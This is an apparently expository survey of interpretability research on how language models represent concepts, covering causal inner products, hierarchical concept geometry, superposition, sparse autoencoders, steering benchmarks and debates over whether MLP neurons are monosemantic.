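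A true causal inner product makes separable concepts orthogonal by definition, so finding them orthogonal can't confirm the definition. The finding is instead a test of the estimated inner product, because Cov(γ) is computed from the whole vocabulary without information about which concepts are separable. The estimate could have left gender and language at 45 degrees.

The steering test adds less evidence than it seems to. Park and colleagues added the gender vector to the last activation on prompts such as "Long live the". This raised the odds of "queen" over "king" and left the odds of "King" over "king" flat. But at this layer, the change in log-odds for any prompt is just the steering strength α times the inner product of the steered concept's direction with the difference between the two words' vectors. The flat result for capitalization is therefore nearly the same measurement as the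 near-zero value for gender and capitalization. A more informative result is that "queen" became the most likely of all 32,000 tokens at a strength of 0.2, since this meant overtaking many words that were not part of the test.

In another experiment, the French⇒Spanish direction, which came only from word pairs, separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the gender direction didn't. This is good evidence that directions from word pairs can be used to detect a concept in context.

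The theory covers only the last layer and concepts that a single next token can express, but Lee and colleagues note that probing and steering usually work best in the middle layers. It is also unclear which word pairs would define a concept like truthfulness or sycophancy.

### Concepts within concepts

Many concepts have no natural opposite. One example is "is an animal", which also contains narrower concepts such as "is a bird". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to these cases by requiring that steering toward "animal" make animal words more likely without changing the odds of one animal against another. If steering favored mammals over birds, the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

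After whitening, every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the animal vector, so the difference between "dog" and "eagle" is orthogonal to that vector. The theory also predicts that the vector for "bird" is the animal vector plus an orthogonal part. For instance, "animal" might be (1, 0, 0), "bird" (1, 1, 0) and "mammal" (1, 0, 1). "Bird" and "mammal" then have a cosine of 0.5 because both contain "animal", but "mammal" minus "bird", (0, −1, 1), is orthogonal to "animal". On this account, related concepts overlap, but the detail that each level of the hierarchy adds is separate.

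The 2024 paper tests this with 593 noun and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. It estimates each concept's vector in Gemma-2B from 70% of the concept's words. The projections of the other 30% onto that vector are close to the predicted value of 1, and those of random words are close to 0.

They also measured how steering along a broad contrast affects a narrower one. The numbers are changes in log-odds, averaged over pairs of words, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

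| Steering direction | Effect on the target contrast | Narrower contrast | Effect on the narrower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The narrower contrasts barely moved on average, but the spread is large, because a shift of 1.22 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 3.4. Steering toward "animal" can noticeably favor a particular reptile over a particular mammal, even though it doesn't favor reptiles over mammals as a group.

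### Would random concepts look the same?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), a critique that began as forum posts, argues that much of this geometry would appear even if the concepts meant nothing.

"King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in first letter and card rank. If a pair's difference had to lie along the direction of every concept it illustrates, all three concepts would share a direction. Averaging over many pairs helps isolate gender, because other pairs, such as "actor" and "actress", differ in gender but not in card rank. It helps less when a concept has only four or five pairs, or when all the pairs share a second difference.

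Golechha and colleagues mainly argue that two random directions in high-dimensional space are almost always nearly orthogonal. In n dimensions, the cosine between them is typically about 1/√n in magnitude, which is 0.016 for LLaMA-2. Whitening brings vectors even closer to orthogonal. They ran the 2024 paper's code on Gemma with emotion categories and with nonsense categories of random objects, and found the same kind of orthogonality in both. They also found it when they replaced the model's unembedding vectors with random ones.

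Whitening can produce the orthogonality that the theory of hierarchies predicts even among words that have nothing in common. Suppose it makes the vectors of all tokens orthogonal, each with length 1. Take any three tokens and let their average be the vector for a category. The category's dot product with each member is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself, so subtracting the category from a member always leaves a vector orthogonal to the category. Real vocabularies have more tokens than dimensions, so this holds only approximately.

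The directions for joy and sadness were also nearly orthogonal, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The original authors replied that a text can make both "joy" and "sad" more likely, so the two concepts are causally separable and should be orthogonal. This is consistent with their definition, but it means steering toward joy would not reduce sadness.

The published version of the 2024 paper has controls that address the larger objection. Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, which turned WordNet into a nonsense hierarchy. They then measured the cosine between each parent concept's vector and the child's vector minus the parent's. The cosine was close to 0 with the real vectors. As the critics would predict, it was also close to 0 with the shuffled vectors, because every word in "mammal" is also in "animal". To break this link,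 they estimated each concept from its own random 70% of words. The cosine stayed near 0 for the real vectors but moved to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones, much further from 0 than chance would produce in 2,048 dimensions.

Another control replaced each concept's parent with a random concept, which moved the cosine far from 0. Lee and colleagues consider this result nearly trivial. If w and r are unrelated vectors, w · r is about 0, so (w − r) · r is about −|r|², which is negative whatever the vectors mean. If w and r also have equal length, the cosine would be about −0.71.

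The shuffling test doesn't have this problem, and it shows that real categories differ from nonsense ones. Animal words share something that carries over from one sample to another. But the test covers only hierarchies. For the 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, the near-zero values between unrelated concepts are about what random directions would give, so most of the evidence comes from the overlaps, such as the one between capitalization and language.

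### Hierarchies from word counts

Even a real pattern need not come from a mechanism that keeps concepts separate. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) derives a similar geometry from how often words appear near each other. Nava and Wyart found that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the distance between two words in WordNet. For example, "tree" occurs with "plant" more often than with "organism".

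They then worked out what this implies for word2vec, an older method that builds word vectors from how often words appear together. In an idealized hierarchy, the direction of greatest variation depends only on how general a word is. The next direction separates the broadest branches, such as plants and animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Both word2vec and Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors matched this pattern much better than chance.

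Nava and Wyart also repeated the parent–child test on vectors they generated from their fitted co-occurrence curve alone. The cosines were again close to 0, though not exactly 0 even without noise. So the near-orthogonality in Gemma could be a by-product of word statistics. If so, it might still be useful for steering, but there would be no reason to expect it to be exact or to hold for concepts that co-occur in other patterns.

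The hierarchy tests, like the original theory, are limited to the last layer and to single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that they can't handle "Babe Ruth" as a kind of baseball player, because the name takes more than one token. It instead proposes mapping a concept's representation at an earlier layer to its parent concept's representation at a later one.

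### Related languages

Languages are a harder test of separability than gender and tense because they share words, spelling and history. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applied the causal inner product to four Germanic and four Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The eight languages form 28 pairs, each giving a contrast such as English⇒French.

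Two contrasts that share a language should overlap. If every language had its own vector, all of equal length and at right angles, English⇒French and French⇒German would have a cosine of −0.5. Contrasts with no language in common are therefore the informative ones. Most of these were nearly orthogonal, but Marinov and colleagues accept that whitening in many dimensions could have caused this. They therefore concentrated on the exceptions, which tended to involve related languages. In Qwen3-4B, for example, the Italian⇒Portuguese direction partly separated French passages from Spanish ones, while the German⇒English direction hardly separated them. Directions between closely related languages were also weaker. Dutch–Swedish word pairs aligned with their common direction less well than English–French pairs did.

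We would expect this if languages were mostly separate but shared some features with their relatives. Shared spelling could explain part of it, though. Marinov and colleagues used only single-token words from languages written in the Latin alphabet, and some of those tokens are also fragments of other words. For instance, the French word "est" is also the start of "estuary".

They also report that the languages in each family form the corners of a simplex, the general name for shapes such as triangles and tetrahedra. The shape is weak evidence, because any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, and Golechha and colleagues found simplices for nonsense categories too. The distances between languages are stronger evidence, since more similar languages were closer together.

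Steering by adding a language direction generally shifted the odds between translated words as intended, and more so at higher strengths. It gave limited control over the text the models generated, and that control depended heavily on the context and on how words split into tokens. Marinov and colleagues suggest that a safety filter developed in English might carry over partly to Spanish or Portuguese and less well to more distant languages, but they did not test one.

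### One hypothesis or several

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that people who debate the hypothesis are often discussing different claims. In their view, a claim about representations is incomplete until it specifies which changes of coordinates leave the representation the same. Different forms of the hypothesis survive different changes:

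| Claim | Changes of coordinates under which it stays true |
|---|---|
| Gender pairs differ by parallel vectors | Any invertible linear change |
| A linear probe can read gender | Any invertible linear change, if the probe changes to match |
| Gender and language are orthogonal | Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling |
| The steering vector for gender has length 3 | Rotations and reflections only |

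In the two-dimensional example, the change of coordinates preserved both readings but not the right angle. Claims of the first two kinds therefore need no inner product, but a claim that two concepts are orthogonal means little without a specified inner product.

Probe vectors and steering vectors also change differently when the coordinates change. In the example, unembedding vectors changed from (p, q) to (p + q, q), and activations from (p, q) to (p, q − p). Probe vectors change the way unembedding vectors do, and steering vectors change the way activations do. Yao and colleagues prove that no conversion between probe vectors and steering vectors works in all coordinates without extra structure such as an inner product.

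Park and colleagues use M to supply that structure. Yao and colleagues think this makes the dispute with Golechha and colleagues more precise, because the question becomes which inner product supports the claim of orthogonality. Since a_G = Mb_G, two researchers who start from the same word pairs but choose different inner products will generally get different steering vectors.

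## The view that concepts overlap and can be unmixed

A space with d dimensions can contain at most d mutually orthogonal directions, and a language model probably represents many more concepts than it has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model stores concepts in directions that overlap slightly, which works because only a few of them matter in any one text. On this view, a suitable method could still recover the concepts and read them one at a time. Some researchers think superposition is rare in practice, but the hypothesis is the main reason for using sparse autoencoders.

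### How many features fit

Random vectors give a lower bound on how many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a space. If each coordinate of a d-dimensional vector is set to 1/√d or −1/√d by a coin flip, the chance that two such vectors have a cosine larger than μ in magnitude is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2), which shrinks quickly as d grows. In the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2, this guarantees about 28,000 directions whose pairwise cosines are all below 0.1 in magnitude. With a limit of 0.15, the guaranteed number rises to about 10 billion.

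Overlapping features interfere with one another. If k features are active, with values between −1 and 1, and each is read using its own vector, the interference in any reading is less than kμ. With ten active features and μ = 0.1, this bound is 1, as large as the signal from a fully active feature. The interference is usually far smaller. At the typical cosine of 0.016, ten contributions with random signs add up to about 0.05.

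Garg and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store m features and read all of them linearly, to within a fixed error, no matter which k of them are active. Going from a thousand stored features to a million doubles this number, while doubling the number of features active at once quadruples it.

They also prove that any choice of representation and probe vectors needs a number of dimensions at least proportional to (k²/log k) log(m/k), so none can do much better. The proof shows that with too few dimensions, some probe must pick up more than ε/k of interference from each of at least 2k other features, where ε is the allowed error. At least k of these contributions have the same sign, so a text in which those k features are active shifts the probe's reading by more than ε.

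Nonlinear methods need fewer dimensions. One such method picks the combination of features with the smallest total value among those that would produce the activation. It needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions, so an activation can contain features that no linear probe reads accurately. These theorems show that this is possible, but they don't establish whether it happens in trained models.

### How a nonlinearity filters interference

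A ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0, can separate two features that share a single dimension. Suppose the activation is h = f_1 − f_2, where f_1 and f_2 are the features' nonnegative values. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, then ReLU(h) = 1 and ReLU(−h) = 0, which are the correct values of f_1 and f_2.

A linear reading can't do this, because f_2 contributes as much to the variation in h as f_1 does. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. With a ReLU, the unexplained share approaches zero as the features become rarer. The ReLU fails only when both features are active. For example, if f_1 is 1.0 and f_2 is 0.8, h is 0.2, and the readings are 0.2 and 0.

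With more features, a negative bias (a constant subtracted before the ReLU) can remove small interference. If interference never exceeds 0.2, subtracting 0.2 gives a reading of 0 whenever the feature is absent. It also lowers a true reading of 1 to 0.8.

Garg and colleagues nevertheless prove that adding a ReLU and a bias to the probes hardly reduces the number of dimensions required. Their theorem requires correct readings for every combination of k active features, including the rare ones in which interference accumulates. Shi and colleagues describe an average benefit over texts, most of which don't contain such combinations.

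### How a sparse autoencoder works

To unmix a real model's activations, researchers first have to find the features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to learn them from a large collection of activations without any labels. It processes an activation h as follows:

1. The encoder computes a score e_j · h + β_j for each feature j, where e_j is the feature's encoder vector and β_j its bias.
2. A sparsity function, such as a ReLU, turns the scores into feature values z_j, most of which are 0.
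3. The decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = z_1 w_1 + … + z_M w_M + β, where w_j is the decoder vector of feature j, M is the number of features and β is a constant vector.

M is much larger than d. Training adjusts all the vectors and biases to reduce the loss

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The penalty is usually the sum of the feature values or the number of them that aren't 0, and λ sets its weight.

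The encoder vector acts as a probe vector and the decoder vector as a representation vector. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat the decoder vector as the feature's representation because an encoder vector may include weights that only cancel something else. The probe in Haufe and colleagues' brain-signal example includes such weights.

Sparsity can settle a question that the activations alone leave open. In the two-dimensional example, the true directions of formality and politeness, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), fit every activation exactly, but so do (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two pairs differ in how many features they need:

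| Text | Activation | Features needed with the true directions | Features needed with (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Polite only | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 2 |
| Formal and polite | (1.6, 0.8) | 2 | 2 |

The true directions need fewer features only because some texts are polite without being formal. Without such texts, the sparsity penalty would not favor those directions.

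### What the sparsity function assumes

With a ReLU, a feature is active where e_j · h + β_j is positive, on one side of a flat boundary. Using a single feature to detect a concept therefore assumes that such a boundary separates activations with the concept from those without it. If a concept's activations formed a ring around all the others, no single ReLU feature could separate them from the rest.

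JumpReLU, a common variant, also uses a flat boundary. It sets scores below a learned threshold to 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. This makes it easier to penalize the number of active features instead of the sum of their values. Penalizing the sum makes the SAE underestimate the values.

A Top-K SAE keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to 0, so it assumes that every token involves the same number of concepts. If the encoder has no biases, doubling an activation doubles every score, and the SAE keeps the same K features. Such an SAE can therefore separate concepts only if they differ in direction. It could not give mild annoyance and rage separate features if they lay at different distances from the origin along the same direction.

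All these variants give each feature a single decoder vector, so a concept represented as a circle, such as the day of the week, has to be spread over several features.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Feature splitting means that an SAE divides one concept among several features. For example, it might learn separate features for legal prose, business emails and academic writing instead of one for formality. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) define a concept as split when a positive combination of the split features' vectors gives the original concept's vector. They note that splitting is most pronounced in SAEs with many features.

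Steering with one of the split features may then produce legal prose rather than formality in general. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the usual method, choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behavior, was not the best way to steer toward it. Features whose vectors resembled a probe's direction for the behavior tended to steer about equally well, which suggests including related features that ranking by correlation leaves out.

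Feature absorption happens when a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. Suppose, as in the theory of hierarchies, that "animal" has the vector (1, 0, 0) and "bird" has (1, 1, 0). An SAE could represent a bird with two features, the animal vector plus the detail (0, 1, 0). But if it learns (1, 1, 0) as a feature, it can rebuild the same activation with only that one. The sparsity penalty favors using fewer features, so the animal feature stays inactive on birds and comes to mean something like "animal, but not a bird".

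Absorption can therefore occur even when training succeeds, because the solution with absorption has the lower loss. It makes features unreliable for detecting or removing a concept. For example, switching off the animal feature would not change how the model represents birds. Adding the animal vector could still work, because the vector is correct.

### When SAEs recover the true features

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyze an SAE that has no biases or sparsity penalty and uses the same vectors for encoding and decoding. They assume that the true features are active independently and that their vectors have pairwise cosines of zero or less. If the overlapping vectors form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the true vectors are an optimal solution for the SAE.

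Even then, the feature values can be wrong. For the pair that shared one dimension, true values of 1.0 and 0.8 gave readings of 0.2 and 0, which Cui and colleagues call feature shrinking. In their example of feature vanishing, three vectors lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, and true values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 produce readings of 0.3, 0 and 0. A better encoder would not fix this, because true values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would produce exactly the same activation.

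These errors disappear if overlapping features are never active together. Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE recovers every feature, with its correct value, in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost no activation contains more than one active feature. Each feature can be rare without activations being this sparse. If a model has 10,000 features and each is active on one token in a thousand, a token still has ten active features on average.

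Chen and colleagues allow several active features per token, up to a fixed number. Features need not be independent, but any two must rarely appear together. Among the tokens where one feature is active, the share where any given other feature is also active must be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. The feature vectors must also be nearly orthogonal, and features must be reasonably strong when present. They prove that, under these conditions, the data determine the feature directions almost exactly, except that another solution may split a feature into parts.

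They also propose a training algorithm that adjusts each feature's bias so that the feature is active on a chosen share of tokens. They prove that a simplified version finds all the true directions if those directions are random. In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6%.

| | Cui and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
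|---|---|---|
| Features active at once | Almost never more than one | Up to a small fixed number |
| Co-occurrence | Features are independent | Every pair is together far less often than 1/√n |
| Directions | Cosines are zero or negative | Nearly orthogonal, and random in the proof about training |
| SAE | No bias, and the same vectors for encoding and decoding | Fixed negative bias, with only the vectors trained |
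| What it recovers | Directions and values | Directions |

The two results are compatible because shrinking and vanishing affect the values of features, while the guarantee from Chen and colleagues covers only the features' directions, which matter most for steering.

But neither theory covers the concepts people usually want to steer. With 10,000 features, Chen and colleagues' condition requires co-occurrence far below 1%, whereas 80% of polite texts in the earlier example were formal. Even without any correlation, a concept present in half of all texts appears alongside every other feature about half the time. The guarantees therefore suit rare, specific features, such as a mention of a particular bridge, better than broad ones such as formality or sentiment. Sparse shift autoencoders, which train on differences between paired texts, rely on other assumptions.

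Checking whether an SAE has found a language model's true features is hard because nobody knows what they are. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as how well a short description predicts when a feature is active. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose vectors barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several such tests, so good scores are weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features. Chen and colleagues trained three types of SAE on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from three random starting points, and found that Top-K SAEs had the least consistent features across starting points.

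### Overlap that helps the model

So far, interference has been a cost, but it helped the word-storing networks of Prieto and colleagues when words were correlated. Their main experiment used the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the". The network compressed the list of words in each passage into fewer numbers, then rebuilt word i as

ReLU(|w_i|² f_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) f_j + β_i), where the sum runs over every other word j

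Here f_i is 1 if word i is present and 0 if not, w_i is its vector, and β_i is a bias. The sum is the interference. If "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, a positive dot product between their vectors helps the network rebuild one when the other is present. When a passage mentions all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel, so the network doesn't wrongly output "Christmas".

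The vector for "Beatles" was too weak for the network to rebuild the word when it appeared alone. In real passages, helpful interference from related words made up for this weakness, and context improved the result in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". The ReLU and negative bias filtered out harmful interference, which suppressed false positives in passages that had the related words but not "Beatles" itself.

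This arrangement produced patterns also seen in language models. Words with related meanings formed clusters. The months formed a circle because January appears with December and February more often than with August. Although no two of the months' vectors were orthogonal, a linear decoder could still read the months, explaining 98% of their variance.

The clusters were clear with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but they returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Each feature needs a vector of length about 1 to stay separate, so the total squared weight is about the number of features. Sharing directions among correlated words can reduce this total to about the number of dimensions. Language models also train with weight decay, but Prieto and colleagues' network is far simpler. Their result therefore shows only that co-occurrence could cause such patterns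 in language models.

Circles can have other causes. Networks that learn modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) also arrange numbers in a circle, even when no pair of numbers appears together more often than any other pair. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to judge the relative positions of US cities, and it learned a map of them. In these cases, the layout represents quantities the network needs for its calculations.

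Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish two kinds of interference in *Spectral Superposition*. Incidental interference occurs when unrelated concepts, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, share dimensions because they rarely appear together. Structural interference occurs when the overlap represents a relation between concepts, such as the order of the days of the week. Unmixing is appropriate for the first kind but loses information about the second.

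Ivanov and colleagues give an example with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a line at right angles to it. A perfect SAE would return five vectors without indicating which belong together. Ivanov and colleagues recover the groups by adding up the matrices w_i w_iᵀ for all the features, where w_i is the vector for feature i. The resulting matrix stretches vectors in the triangle's plane by 3/2 and vectors along the heads-tails line by 2. Each factor is the number of features in the group divided by the number of dimensions they share. The method would need more information to separate two groups with the same ratio, such as two coins. Most of the theory concerns small artificial networks.

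In this geometry, adding the vector for "rock" raises the projection onto "rock" by 1 and lowers the projections onto "paper" and "scissors" by 0.5 each. This makes sense because a player who chooses rock has not chosen paper. Removing all overlap would also remove this relation. By contrast, steering toward "December" might also bring up Christmas, and whether that is a side effect depends on what the user wanted.

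### How well SAE features steer

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared steering methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the target concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them gives a 0 overall.

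| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Rank-one trained vectors (one trained direction per concept) | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| SAE features | 0.165 |

SAE features came last of these four, but difference of means, which uses labeled examples, also did poorly. The benchmark measures control, so a low score doesn't mean that the SAE failed to separate the concepts. Choosing the SAE features that best detected each concept didn't improve steering.

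Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer an explanation: the features that detect a concept in the input are seldom the ones that produce it in the output. For each feature, they applied the model's final output step to the decoder vector and listed the 20 tokens it promoted most. They then computed two scores:

- The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on this list.
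- The output score measures how likely the top-ranked token on the list becomes when the feature is strongly amplified after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost 0. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it to a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

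In a sample of 100 features from each layer, those with high input scores were mostly in early layers and those with high output scores were mostly in late ones. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often promoted words that usually follow the concept. For example, amplifying a "contact" feature produced "lenses".

Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on the 9-billion-parameter model, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1:

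| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues' own run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with high output scores | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Rank-one trained vectors, as AxBench reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |

The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to AxBench's figures. Compared with their own unfiltered run, scores rose by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. Filtering also drops concepts whose features have low output scores, while the figures for trained vectors cover all concepts. In their sample from all layers, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features. The results show that the output score can predict which SAE features will steer well, but not that SAEs match trained vectors on any given concept. The score also works better for concepts expressed by a few particular words, such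 as hair, than for concepts like sarcasm.

Jørgensen and Hansen think the labels were a bigger problem. AxBench relied on existing SAE feature descriptions written by language models. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. For several forums, the resulting features steered about as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, though not as well as prompting. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference.

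This comparison also favors SAEs, because the procedure picks the concepts for which it finds a well-matched feature. But it is good evidence that some SAE directions both detect and control a concept, and that earlier tests often missed them. Finding those directions required labeled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

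## The view that a model's neurons already separate concepts

In 2026, several groups argued that the neurons in a model's multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) already separate concepts fairly well, and that many neurons looked mixed only because researchers had weak tools for studying them. These groups consider the usual reason for training SAEs, the belief that a model's own units mix concepts, mostly wrong. If they are right, a single neuron could supply a steering vector without extra training.

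### How an MLP neuron works

The activation of a neuron is a single number, unlike the activation vectors discussed so far. In most current language models, a neuron computes it from a token's activation vector h (after a standard rescaling) as

n = SiLU(p · h) × (q · h)

Here p and q are fixed vectors. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly 0, so the first factor acts as a gate. When the gate is open, n has the same sign as the second factor.

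The neuron then adds nw to the residual stream, where w is the neuron's output vector, which is also fixed. The whole MLP layer adds the sum of its neurons' contributions, n_1 w_1 + n_2 w_2 + ….

The two signs of a neuron's activation are called its poles. The neuron adds a positive multiple of w at its positive pole and a positive multiple of −w at its negative pole, so the two poles can have different effects.

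Individual neurons are a more natural place to look for concepts than individual coordinates of the residual stream. Unlike a rotation of the residual stream, a rotation of the neurons' activations would change the model's behavior, because the model applies SiLU to each neuron separately. Training may therefore favor lining concepts up with neurons, but this doesn't guarantee one concept per neuron.

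### Why neurons looked mixed

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts each activate it strongly and changing its activation affects behavior related to both. *NeuronScope* (2026) states the usual view that many neurons respond to several distinct, often unrelated patterns.

The essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), by an interpretability researcher at Goodfire, reviews earlier evidence that had suggested neurons mix concepts. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a 2023 study of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Another project that year, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Superposition seemed to explain these results.

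Cammarata now attributes much of the apparent mixing of concepts to the tools used to interpret neurons. A neuron that responds to the Titanic also seemed to respond to unrelated text, but in those cases it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a neuron whose automatic label was about the names of particular scholars. Looking at the examples themselves, they found that its positive pole responded to the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino", and its negative pole to plural nouns and verbs in other languages. Two names joined by "and" take a plural verb, so this apparently odd mixture may mostly reflect grammatical number.

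### Tracing a computation through neurons

Arora and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't require anyone to judge what a neuron means. They measured how many of the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B it takes to account for subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "have" rather than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

They estimated each neuron's effect from 300 pairs of sentences with singular and plural subjects, and kept the neurons with the largest effects. On 40 new pairs, they replaced the activations of all the other neurons with their averages and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. They also did the reverse, replacing only the activations of the neurons they had kept, which should remove the preference.

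About 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, counting a neuron separately for each token. The number was about as small for features from SAEs trained on the MLP layers' outputs. Results on two Gemma-2 models were similar.

Earlier comparisons favored SAEs partly because they used the MLP layer's output coordinates, which sum the neurons' contributions. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many of those coordinates as neurons. They also estimated effects with a more accurate method, which closed the rest of the gap.

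A small set of neurons can control a behavior even if each neuron also does other things. A second experiment is better evidence about what the neurons represent. It used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had large effects. Arora and colleagues chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Amplifying or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Across the 50 questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron could usually change the top answer from the capital to the state.

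Some neurons therefore have clear, specific roles. Since Arora and colleagues chose the 23 by hand, the experiment doesn't show how common such neurons are.

### Counting a neuron's jobs

Cammarata gives a rough estimate for Qwen3-32B, based on preliminary audits:

| Share of poles | Description |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
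| 2–4% | Not yet understood |

These are percentages of poles, not neurons. A neuron with one job at its positive pole and an unrelated job at its negative pole counts as two clean poles. If the poles without one main job were spread at random across neurons, about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole, and even in those neurons the two jobs could be different.

The figures also depend on what counts as one concept, as Cammarata acknowledges. For example, an auditor must decide whether similar idioms in two languages are one concept or two. Including weaker activations also makes a neuron look broader. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. The Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In smaller samples that include only strong activations, Cammarata estimates that about 97%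 of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures.

A generous definition makes sense for testing whether neurons combine concepts at random. It is less helpful for steering, because someone may want to change one of two related concepts without changing the other.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), takes a less subjective approach. It groups a neuron's activations by which parts of the model cause them and which parts use them, and calls each group a mode. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some neurons were polysemantic, such as one that responds to Colorado but also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

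Tigges and colleagues also used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons. Given these descriptions, another model could distinguish text that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text is rarely about anything close to the neuron's concept.

They justify focusing on strong activations by showing that weak ones matter little. Setting the weakest 92.2% to zero for each token raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. The figure leaves out one MLP that processes every token.

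inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron is easy to understand, understanding what a large model does with one token may not be.

Another critique, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), points out that the results depend on the texts Goodfire used, and suggests testing on gibberish and on attempts to bypass a model's safety training. A neuron could have one role in ordinary text and others in unusual text.

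Transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but are trained to approximate an MLP layer's output, provide separate evidence. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features closely match individual neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, the neurons' strongest activations were about as interpretable as the transcoder's features. This supports the view that neurons are often good units of analysis, regardless of the exact percentage that have a single function.

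### How neurons may acquire several meanings

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and extends to related ones during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so the trained neuron might look like an arbitrary mixture to someone who hadn't seen the "diy" step.

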